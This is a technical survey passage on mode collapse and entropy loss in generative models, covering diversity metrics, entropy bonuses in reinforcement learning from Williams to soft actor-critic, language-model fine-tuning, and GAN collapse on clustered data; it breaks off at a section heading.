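# Mode collapse and entropy loss in fine-tuned generative models: from adversarial networks and reinforcement learning to language models

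## Output variety: what it is, how it is lost and how it is measured

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other items resembling its training data. Mode collapse is a failure in which the model produces only a few of the kinds of output it should. Researchers first studied it under that name in generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators introduced in 2014. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, had dealt with a related loss of randomness since the early 1990s. Large language models also lose variety, mostly during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

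### Distributions, modes and entropy

A generative model defines a probability distribution, which gives every possible output a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. A language model does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the text so far. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

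A mode is a region of outputs to which the distribution gives high probability. In text, this region is usually an idea rather than an exact string. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and sampled 100 metaphors about time from it. Of these, 48% described time as a river, and they belong to the same mode even if their wording differs. How strongly a model concentrates on one idea also depends on the prompt. For metaphors about hope, the most common image was a window, which accounted for only 13%.

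Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals H = −Σ p log p. If four possible answers each have probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, about 1.39 with natural logarithms, which is the maximum for four outcomes. If one answer has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes, which is 4 for the even distribution and about 1.18 for the uneven one. For a language model, researchers usually report policy entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in an answer.

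The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is defined as D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric. Let p be a target distribution and q the model. The forward divergence, D(p‖q), averages over the target's outcomes, so it is large when the model gives almost no probability to outcomes that are likely under the target. The reverse divergence, D(q‖p), averages over the model's own outcomes, so it gives little weight to outcomes the model rarely or never produces. With the even distribution above as the target and the lopsided one as the model, the forward divergence is about 2.08 and the reverse about 1.22. If the model gave three of the answers zero probability, the forward divergence would be infinite and the reverse only 1.39.

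This is why forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". A model too simple to match its target will spread over all of it if trained to minimize forward KL, and settle on part of it if trained to minimize reverse KL. This intuition concerns imperfect fits, and researchers dispute how far it explains what happens in language models.

### Policies, rewards and the stages of fine-tuning

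Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action (here, each next token). A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. The advantage is how much better an answer scored than the policy's average. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and a model gets an arithmetic problem right a quarter of the time. Its average reward is 0.25, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

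Policy-gradient methods sample some answers and adjust the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable. In symbols, the update follows the average of A·∇log π(y|x), where A is the advantage and π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. This rule has no term that preserves the probability of a second good answer, so if two answers are equally good and the sampler draws one more often, the updates also raise that one's probability more often.

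The starting point for an assistant is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set out the standard route from there. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then collect human judgements between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements as a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy learns to raise that number, minus a KL penalty:

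R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β·D(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

Here RM is the reward model's score, and the penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model, in this case the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. The trained policy is the first argument of the divergence, so this is the reverse form.

Two later methods change the source of the training signal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Fortier and colleagues studied two open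 families of models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whose developers apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

### Mode collapse, entropy collapse, temperature and model collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model stops producing some kinds of output. In entropy collapse, the entropy of the model's token probabilities (policy entropy) falls close to zero during training, so sampling yields almost the same text each time. A model with zero entropy has only one output per prompt, so it has also undergone mode collapse. When entropy is above zero, either kind of collapse can occur without the other.

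The entropy of a model's answers doesn't measure how many different ideas they contain. Suppose a model asked to name a cat always suggests Luna, but phrases the suggestion in a thousand equally likely ways. The entropy over whole answers is log 1000, or about 6.9, even though every answer contains the same idea. Suppose another model answers a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No" at even odds, then gives a fixed 99-token argument for that answer. The entropy over whole answers is only 0.69, or about 0.007 per token, even though the two answers are opposites. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a pattern close to the cat-name example, in which wording stayed varied while meaning narrowed.

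Temperature is a sampler setting. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The output becomes more predictable, but the model's weights don't change, so setting T back to 1 restores the original probabilities.

The size of this effect matters when a study compares models at a single temperature. Karouzos and colleagues ran everything at 0.6, although the developers of the Olmo 3 base model recommend 1.0. Compared with the recommended settings, theirs lowered the base model's variety of meaning by 11% on average over 15 tasks. The first fine-tuning stage of the Think models, the branch of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, lowered it by 62%. Although this gap is wide, the 11% probably understates the effect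 of temperature alone, because the recommended settings also discard more of the improbable tokens (a top-p of 0.7 against 0.95), which reduces variety.

Model collapse, despite the similar name, is the degradation that occurs when models train on the outputs of earlier models, generation after generation. Rare material disappears first, and eventually most of the variation does too. The same thing happens when a bell curve is fitted to some data and then repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from the previous fit. Sampling errors accumulate, and the fitted spread eventually shrinks towards zero. RLHF can narrow a model without any such chain of generations. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, because developers often use other models to write their SFT examples. The Think models, for example, learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two "teacher" models.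 This is a single step of imitation rather than a recursive loop, but it still passes habits from one model to another.

### Measuring the variety of a set of answers

Researchers typically sample a fixed number of answers to a prompt, often 16, and score the set for variety. Which differences between answers count depends on the score used.

The simplest count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the total penalises long texts, because words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides instead by the number of distinct items that random drawing would produce. With U distinct n-grams among N in total, and a vocabulary of size V,

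EAD = U / (V·[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N])

and the published scores average this over n from 1 to 5. In a ten-word vocabulary, a five-word text with four distinct words and a ten-word text with six have raw ratios of 0.8 and 0.6. Their adjusted scores are 0.98 and 0.92. EAD concerns wording only.

To compare answers by meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that answers with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. A distance of zero means that the answers match, and a distance near one means that they have little in common. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both use Sentence-BERT embeddings for this. Fortier and colleagues report the average similarity instead, so higher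 numbers mean less variety. They also use a different embedding model, so their results cannot be converted to match the other two.

Contradiction-based diversity uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. The score is 1 minus the average, over all pairs, of the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability. Answers that all entail one another score near 0, unrelated answers score about 1, and a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs entailment on average. The classifiers were trained on single sentences, so applying them to long answers requires makeshift matching of sentences. A high score is also ambiguous. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictions among a model's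 answers on contested topics reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. Their score starts from a table K of similarities between n items, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of K/n are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like probabilities, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

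VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, the number of items, when no two have anything in common. Sixteen answers that split evenly into two unrelated groups of duplicates score 2, and a split of fifteen to one scores 1.26. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, places the score in a family of measures, most of which can be interpreted as counts of distinct elements or modes.

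The Vendi score's main advantage over average distance is that it can be read as a count. As the number of equally common, unrelated modes goes from two to four to eight, average distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. The two measures are not independent evidence if both are computed from the same embeddings, as they are in the Olmo 3 study. Because unrelated nonsense would score very well, Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the Vendi score with a measure of quality.

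For programs, sentence-level tools fit badly. Researchers can instead parse each program into its syntax tree and measure how few fragments two trees share.

How well these measures track human judgement is not fully settled. Kirk and colleagues defend their three measures (EAD, Sentence-BERT distance and NLI) by citing a 2021 evaluation by Tevet and Berant, which they say shows good alignment with human ratings of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same evaluation as evidence that automatic measures lag behind human judgements. They add that a spread of scores does not show which viewpoints a model has lost.

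Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it applies only where answers can be checked. Given n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, so its pass@16 is 50%. The other has an even chance on every problem, so its pass@16 is above 99.99%.

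Pass@k thus depends on variety, but it also depends on skill. Karouzos and colleagues found that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the final Think model scored higher than Instruct, the Olmo 3 branch that answers directly, with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with sixteen (95.7% to 98.2%). They attributed the reversal to Think repeating the same solutions. However, Instruct's lead at sixteen attempts is about four problems, and Think's programs were more varied than Instruct's by embedding distance (0.117 against 0.093).

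### One prompt or many

A model's output can lack variety in two ways. The model may give the same answer each time it receives a given prompt, or its answers to different prompts may sound alike. Kirk and colleagues measured these separately, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the diversity score of each prompt's 16 answers, averaged over the prompts. Across-input diversity is the score of a pool containing the first answer to every prompt. A model that always gives the same summary of a given article, but a different one for each article, would have the lowest per-input diversity and quite high across-input diversity.

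Their experiment also shows where such scores can mislead. Initial runs on open-ended instructions found no meaningful differences in diversity. The team suspected the measures were at fault, because they suit short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Karouzos and colleagues reply that length does not predict diversity in their data, where two tasks with answers of about 140 words have average distances of 0.128 and 0.262. This evidence compares different tasks, so it leaves open whether length distorts a comparison between two models on the same task.

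### Variety that consists of errors

Wrong answers tend to differ from the right answer and from one another, so a model that makes fewer mistakes gets a lower score for variety even if it has lost nothing of value. For example, a model that always got a sum right in the same words would have a Vendi score of 1, and there would be no reason to want a higher score.

The remedy is to compute the score again on correct answers alone. On HumanEval, the embedding distance falls from 0.411 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.093 for the final Instruct model across all programs, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones, a drop about a tenth as large. The base model seldom succeeds, so its figure for correct programs is based on few examples, and Karouzos and colleagues give two different accuracies for it on this benchmark, 1.6% and 18%. Errors explain little of the drop on IFEval, a test of following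 explicit formatting instructions. The distance there falls from 0.349 to 0.154 over all answers and from 0.333 to 0.155 over correct ones.

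## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning, 1991 to 2020

An entropy bonus is a term added to the reward to favour unpredictable policies. The learner maximises its expected reward plus αH, where H is the policy's entropy and the coefficient α sets its weight. Researchers introduced the bonus because policy-gradient learners often commit to one action before they have found the best one.

### Why policy-gradient learners settle too early

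A policy-gradient learner can only reinforce actions that it samples, and reinforcing an action makes the learner more likely to sample it again. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described where this leads in the simplest member of REINFORCE, an early family of policy-gradient algorithms. The learner chooses between two actions and picks the first with probability p. After each choice it receives a reward r of 0 or 1 and changes p by

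Δp = ρ·r·(y − p)

where ρ is the learning rate, and y is 1 if it chose the first action and 0 if it chose the second.

Suppose that both actions always earn a reward of 1 and that ρ is 0.1. From p = 0.5, choosing the first action moves p to 0.55 and choosing the second moves it to 0.45. The average change is zero, but the random steps accumulate until the learner always chooses the same action, even though the two are equally good. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at even odds and zero when the learner always makes the same choice. Its average is multiplied by 1 − ρ², or 0.99, at every update, so after 500 updates it is below 1% of its starting value. Which action the learner settles on is random. If p starts at 0.7, it settles on the first action with probability 0.7. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, similarly proved that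 when a language model trains repeatedly on its own samples, expected entropy falls even if every answer gets the same reward, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update.

Unequal rewards add a drift towards the better action, but Williams notes that the two-action learner always converges to a single action, sometimes the worse one. He compares it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers. Even if the walk leans towards one barrier, it sometimes reaches the other and stays there.

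Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, drawing the worse action lowers its probability, so every update moves towards the better action. However, this can't help with an action the learner has never tried, because the baseline reflects only the rewards received so far.

The same problem arises when an action is a number, such as the force a motor applies. The policy is usually a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. REINFORCE reduces σ whenever a sample within one σ of the mean earns a better-than-average reward, and about two thirds of all samples fall within that range. Williams found that if rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, σ can shrink to zero before μ reaches any local maximum of the reward.

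A policy that commits to an action too early is slow to recover. Most policies over a list of actions are softmax policies, which give each action a score, exponentiate the scores and rescale them to add up to one. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an action's score is π(a)·A(a), the action's probability times its advantage. An action with an advantage of 0.5 and a probability of one in a million has a slope of 0.0000005. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved that the gradient of a softmax policy is never larger than twice the policy's entropy, summed over the steps of an episode. Learning therefore almost stops when entropy is close to zero, even if much better actions exist.

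### From Williams and Peng to A3C

Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used reinforcement learning to try to maximise a function. A small network of random on-off units proposed an input, and the function's value at that input was the reward. The REINFORCE algorithm tended to stop at local optima, inputs better than their neighbours but not the best overall, so Williams and Peng tried several modifications. One of them, REINFORCE/MENT, added entropy to the reward and did especially well on tasks that called for a hierarchically organised search.

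In a sampled update, the bonus amounts to an extra reward of −α log π(a) for the chosen action. At α = 0.01, an action with probability 0.9 gets an extra 0.001, and one with probability 0.001 gets 0.069. The bonus therefore makes rare actions more attractive relative to common ones. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) warns that this extra reward can be arbitrarily large for a single sample, although its average, the entropy, stays bounded.

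The bonus became standard with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates V(s), the total reward the policy will go on to collect from the current situation, or state, s. If R is the reward that follows an action, then R − V(s) estimates the action's advantage. A3C follows the gradient

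∇log π(a|s)·(R − V(s)) + α∇H(π(·|s))

A3C's developers set α to 0.01 for Atari video games and a car-racing simulator, and to 0.0001 for simulated robots with continuous movements. They credited the idea to Williams and Peng and reported that it improved exploration, but they published no comparison of runs with and without it. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes the bonus as a typical part of A3C.

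An entropy bonus randomises each action separately, so it is unlikely to find a reward that requires a long series of correct moves. If the reward requires 20 particular choices in a row from four actions, even a completely random policy finds it only about once in a trillion attempts. A3C's best version averaged 623% of human performance over 57 Atari games, against 464% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make many correct moves before scoring anything, it scored 41 points, fewer than the 50 of an older algorithm, DQN.

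### The best policy for a single decision

For a single decision, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy has an exact form. Let r(a) be the reward for action a, and let the learner choose probabilities p(a), adding up to one, to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(a)·r(a) − α Σ p(a) log p(a)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise J, so its derivative must be the same for every action. That derivative is r(a) − α log p(a) − α. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(a) gives

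p*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α)

Substituting this into the objective gives J(p) = α log Z − α·D(p‖p*). The only optimum is p*, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by α times its reverse KL divergence from p*.

With three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the optimum changes with α as follows.

| α | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
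| 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.1, the policy regularly takes the second-best action and earns about 3% less than the attainable reward. At α = 0.01, it is nearly deterministic even with the bonus.

At the optimum, the odds between two actions are exp((r₁ − r₂)/α), so they depend only on the reward gap relative to α. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing α by ten. A coefficient of 0.01 can therefore be strong in one task and negligible in another.

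At α = 0, every way of dividing probability between actions with equal rewards has the same value, so nothing counters the random drift in Williams's two-action learner. Any positive α makes the even split the unique optimum, but a tiny α may be too weak to overcome sampling noise.

### Counting future entropy

The entropy term in A3C counts only the policy's entropy in the current state. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy, weighted by a coefficient α, to the reward at every step of an episode, so an action also gains value if it leads to states where the policy has high entropy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) called a bonus on the current step "naive" and one that counts later steps "proper".

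The two versions can have different optimal policies. Suppose going left leads to a single exit, going right leads to a room with ten exits, and every exit earns a reward of 1. With a bonus on the current step only, both directions have the same value, so the optimal policy goes left half the time. With future entropy included, going right is worth an extra α log 10, which makes the odds of going right ten to one. The policy then goes right 91% of the time and uses all 11 exits equally often. More generally, if actions have predictable consequences and future rewards count in full, the optimal policy follows each whole path with probability proportional to exp(r(path)/α).

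This distribution over paths first appeared in work on a different problem, inferring rewards from behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied it to the routes of taxi drivers. Many distributions can fit the same routes, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond what the routes show. Ziebart's 2010 dissertation extended the method to environments where actions have random results.

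The calculation for a single decision carries over to long episodes if a long-term value replaces the immediate reward. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, plus all later rewards and entropy bonuses. The best policy and the value of the state are then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)
V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The second formula is a "soft" maximum. For Q values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 at α = 0.1, it gives 1.031, made up of 0.973 in expected reward and 0.058 in entropy bonus. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary maximum, 1.0.

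*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) introduced soft Q-learning, in which a neural network learns Q and the policy samples actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). Sampling from this distribution is difficult when actions are continuous. Soft actor-critic (2018), from an overlapping group, trains a separate policy network to minimise the reverse KL divergence from that distribution. The policy network usually produces a single bell curve, and a function then squeezes its output into the permitted range. If there are two good ways to act, the policy may therefore settle on one, even though the objective favours both.

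Policy-gradient methods can also take future entropy into account. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2019) derives the gradient for this case and uses it to build "soft" versions of A3C and several other algorithms.

### Tuning α to a target entropy

Choosing α by hand is awkward because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, and a policy's rewards change as it improves. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja and colleagues fixed a target entropy instead and let training find the coefficient. The policy maximises reward subject to the constraint that its average entropy is at least a target H₀, and α is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. After each batch of data, the algorithm updates it by

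α ← α − η·(H(π) − H₀)

where η is a small step size. With a target of 1.0, a current entropy of 0.6 and η = 0.01, the coefficient rises by 0.004. It keeps rising until the policy becomes random enough, and falls when entropy exceeds the target. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

For continuous actions, the developers set the target to −1 for each dimension of the action, so HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, has a target of −6. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative because it measures spread relative to an interval of length one. A uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37 has entropy −1, so if each motor accepts values from −1 to 1, the target corresponds to random variation over about 18% of the range. Automatic tuning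 removes the need to guess α, but someone still has to decide how random the policy should be, and the default target is a rule of thumb.

### What the bonus did in experiments and proofs

An entropy bonus can help even a learner that already knows the exact effect of every action, so its benefit is not limited to better exploration. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this in a five-by-five grid. An agent with four possible moves started in one corner, and two other corners held rewards, one larger than the other. The team computed the gradient exactly, with no sampling. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward, but none did with a bonus that faded during training.

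To find out why, they changed the policy's weights slightly in many random directions. At the poor solution, no direction they tried improved the original objective, but many improved the objective with entropy. Along a straight line in weight space from the poor solution to the good one, the original objective fell before it rose. This dip disappeared when they used a more random policy and the objective with entropy. The bonus therefore changed the shape of the objective as well as the data the learner would see.

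The team then turned to simulated robots, for which they set the spread σ of a bell-curve policy directly instead of adding a bonus. In Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged and a two-legged robot, policies trained with more randomness (σ above 0.1) ended with average rewards two to eight times as high as those trained at σ = 0.1. They also tolerated larger learning rates, ten times larger at σ = 1. In HalfCheetah, every level of randomness led to similar final rewards. The team did only five runs per setting and cautions that its statistical power is limited. Because σ was fixed, these runs provide evidence about random policies, but only indirect evidence about the bonus that produces them.

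In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), Mei and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why an entropy bonus can speed up learning. They assumed exact gradients and a softmax policy with a separate score for every state and action. Without a bonus, the gap to the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Adding a bonus makes convergence exponential, but to the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy. In the three-action example at α = 0.1, that policy still picks the second-best action 27% of the time. Reaching the highest reward requires lowering α during training, which gives up some of the speed.

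*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large experimental study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, found much less benefit. It tested entropy both as a bonus and as a constraint with a minimum level, along with several KL penalties. None helped significantly on the simulated robots, except on HalfCheetah, where all the constraints helped and the entropy constraint helped most. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that KL penalties could be redundant because their learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), already limits how far the policy moves in one update. They also suggest that the initial policy, which they had chosen carefully, may have explored enough without a bonus.

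The second explanation partly reconciles this study with Ahmed's. The comparison with a policy held at σ = 0.1 shows the effect of too little randomness, whereas a well-initialised policy may have enough from the start. The HalfCheetah results are harder to explain, because extra randomness made little difference to the final reward in one study, while entropy helped in the other. The value of an entropy bonus seems to depend as much on the rest of the algorithm as on the task.

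### Three reasons to add entropy

The classical work used the same entropy term for several purposes that are easy to confuse. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* gives a typical list of its believed benefits: exploration, a better-shaped loss and faster convergence. Exploration helps a learner discover rewards it hasn't yet seen. The other two make it easier to improve a policy even when the rewards are known, as in Ahmed's grid. All three benefits apply during training, so a developer can gradually reduce α to zero once the policy is good and end up with a deterministic policy.

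Keeping the final policy varied is a separate goal, and it requires α to stay above zero. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues used soft Q-learning to train a simulated four-legged robot, rewarding it for speed in any direction. The policy learned to run in many directions instead of picking one, which made it a better starting point for later tasks that required a specific direction. Researchers usually judged success by reward, however. In the main evaluations of soft actor-critic, the robots took the mean action at every step, which discarded the policy's randomness and generally scored better. Most of the evidence for entropy bonuses therefore shows that they led to higher rewards, and little of it tests whether they kept several good solutions in use.

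The successes also came from problems with few actions. Ahmed's grid has four actions, an Atari controller has at most 18, Hopper has three motors and Walker2d has six. *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space* notes the same of the best-known deep reinforcement learning results, in Atari games and Go. According to Shen, control tasks and games typically have hundreds of actions. A language model chooses from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens at each step.

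The number of actions matters because the bonus raises the probability of every unlikely action, good or bad. Suppose one action earns 1, all others earn 0, and α is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the good action a weight of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and each of the others a weight of 1. With 18 actions, the good one gets 99.9% of the probability. With 100,000 actions, it gets 18%. In this single decision, lowering α to about 0.054 would bring it back to 99.9%, but long sequences make the problem worse. Shen derived an upper limit on the reward that a fully trained policy loses to the bonus:

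α·(n·log|A| − log|A*|)

Here n is the number of steps, |A| is the number of actions at each step and |A*| is the number of optimal sequences. The limit can be far above the true loss. In the 18-action example the limit is 0.29, but the policy loses less than 0.001. With 100,000 actions the limit is 1.15, which is more than the entire reward, and the true loss is 0.82.

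## Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks: causes and tests, 2014 to 2018

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) compared the generator to a reinforcement learner, because it receives a score for the image it produced but never an example of the image it should have produced. Unlike an ordinary reward, this score changes as the discriminator learns, and the generator also receives the score's gradient. The objective contains no entropy bonus, so only the discriminator can keep the output varied.

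### How the two networks train

The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). The discriminator D turns an image x into a number between 0 and 1. In each round, the training program takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D to rate the real images higher and the generated ones lower. It then generates a new batch and adjusts G so that D rates its images higher. Both updates come from one objective, which D maximises and G minimises:

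V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images and the second is over random values of z. Early in training, D gives generated images a near-zero probability of being real, so the second term gives G almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which became the more common choice.

For a fixed generator, an image x contributes p_data(x)·log D(x) + p_g(x)·log(1 − D(x)) to the objective, where p_data and p_g are its probabilities under the data and the generator. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best discriminator:

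D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 + 2·JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. This is the average of the KL divergences of p_data and p_g from their even mixture. It is zero only when the two distributions match, so the generator minimizes V by matching the data distribution exactly, and D then outputs ½ everywhere.

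In principle, this rules out mode collapse. Suppose the data has eight equally common modes and the generator produces only one of them. Then D* is 1/9 at that mode and 1 at the others, and V is −0.39. If the generator covered all eight evenly, V would fall to −1.39, which is better for the generator. However, the proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator only once per generator update.

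### Collapse on a ring of eight clusters

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator would map too many values of z to the same image, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". By 2016, Goodfellow considered complete collapse rare and partial collapse common. In partial collapse, a generator might repeat the same colours and textures in many images, or show the same dog from different angles. The 2022 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* illustrates complete collapse with a GAN that produces only sixes after training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

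Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied collapse on two-dimensional data that is easy to plot. Each training point is drawn from one of eight Gaussian clusters spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. The clusters have a standard deviation of 0.02 and neighbouring centres are about 1.5 apart, so the modes are well separated. The standard GAN never covered all eight clusters at once. It put nearly all its points in one cluster, then moved them to another, and continued around the circle without settling.

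The formula for D* shows why this can happen. When all the generated points are in cluster A, the best discriminator outputs 1/9 there and 1 at the other seven clusters. Under the −log D loss, a point in A has a loss of 2.20 and a point in any other cluster has a loss of 0, so the generator moves its points, say to B. D* then falls to 1/9 at B and returns to 1 at A, so the loss at A is again 0, as it is at every cluster except B. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports the same behaviour on a ring of six wider clusters. Metz and colleagues also trained a recurrent generator, which draws an image one column at a time, on MNIST, and it cycled through shapes resembling digits.

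### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues analysed a game in which the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is then optimised against it, giving D*. If the discriminator is fixed first instead, the generator does best by mapping every z to the single image that D rates most highly. Goodfellow calls the first order minimax and the second maximin. Training alternates or combines small steps by both networks, so it follows neither order exactly, but he suggests that it often behaves like maximin. Metz and colleagues describe each update of a standard generator as a partial collapse towards a single point.

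Gradient steps can also fail to reach an equilibrium in much simpler games. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy while the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With continuous updates, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x, so the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If both players instead take simultaneous steps of size η, the pair spirals outward, and its squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step.

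Metz and colleagues used a method called unrolling, in which each generator update accounts for several future updates to the discriminator. The generator then covered all eight clusters. This supports the idea that the generator collapses because its updates don't account for how the discriminator will change in response. It is less clear why collapse is so often only partial, since the best output against a fixed discriminator is a single image.

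### Whether the divergence is to blame

Another explanation blames the quantity that the generator minimises. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) showed that, with an optimal discriminator, the gradient of the −log D cost is the gradient of

D(p_g‖p_data) − 2·JSD

The first term is the reverse, "mode-seeking" KL divergence. The paper argues that the second term shouldn't change this tendency, because it is symmetric. The 2022 survey still gives reverse KL as the cause of collapse.

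The formula supports only a mild version of this claim. Its terms combine to give twice the KL divergence of the even mixture from the data, which is zero only when the generator matches the data. In the eight-mode example, this quantity is 0.04 when the generator misses one mode and 1.09 when it misses seven. The small penalty for losing one mode may explain small omissions, but a generator that minimised this quantity well would not stay in a single cluster.

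Goodfellow had already argued in 2016 that the choice of divergence was not the main cause of mode collapse. GANs trained with costs that approximate forward KL also produced few modes, and reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent, whereas GANs often produce fewer. He concluded that the training procedure was the cause. The forward-KL result does not isolate the effect of the divergence, however, because those costs correspond to forward KL only if the discriminator is optimal. If it is not, changing the cost may leave the cause of the collapse in place.

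### A discriminator that rates images one at a time

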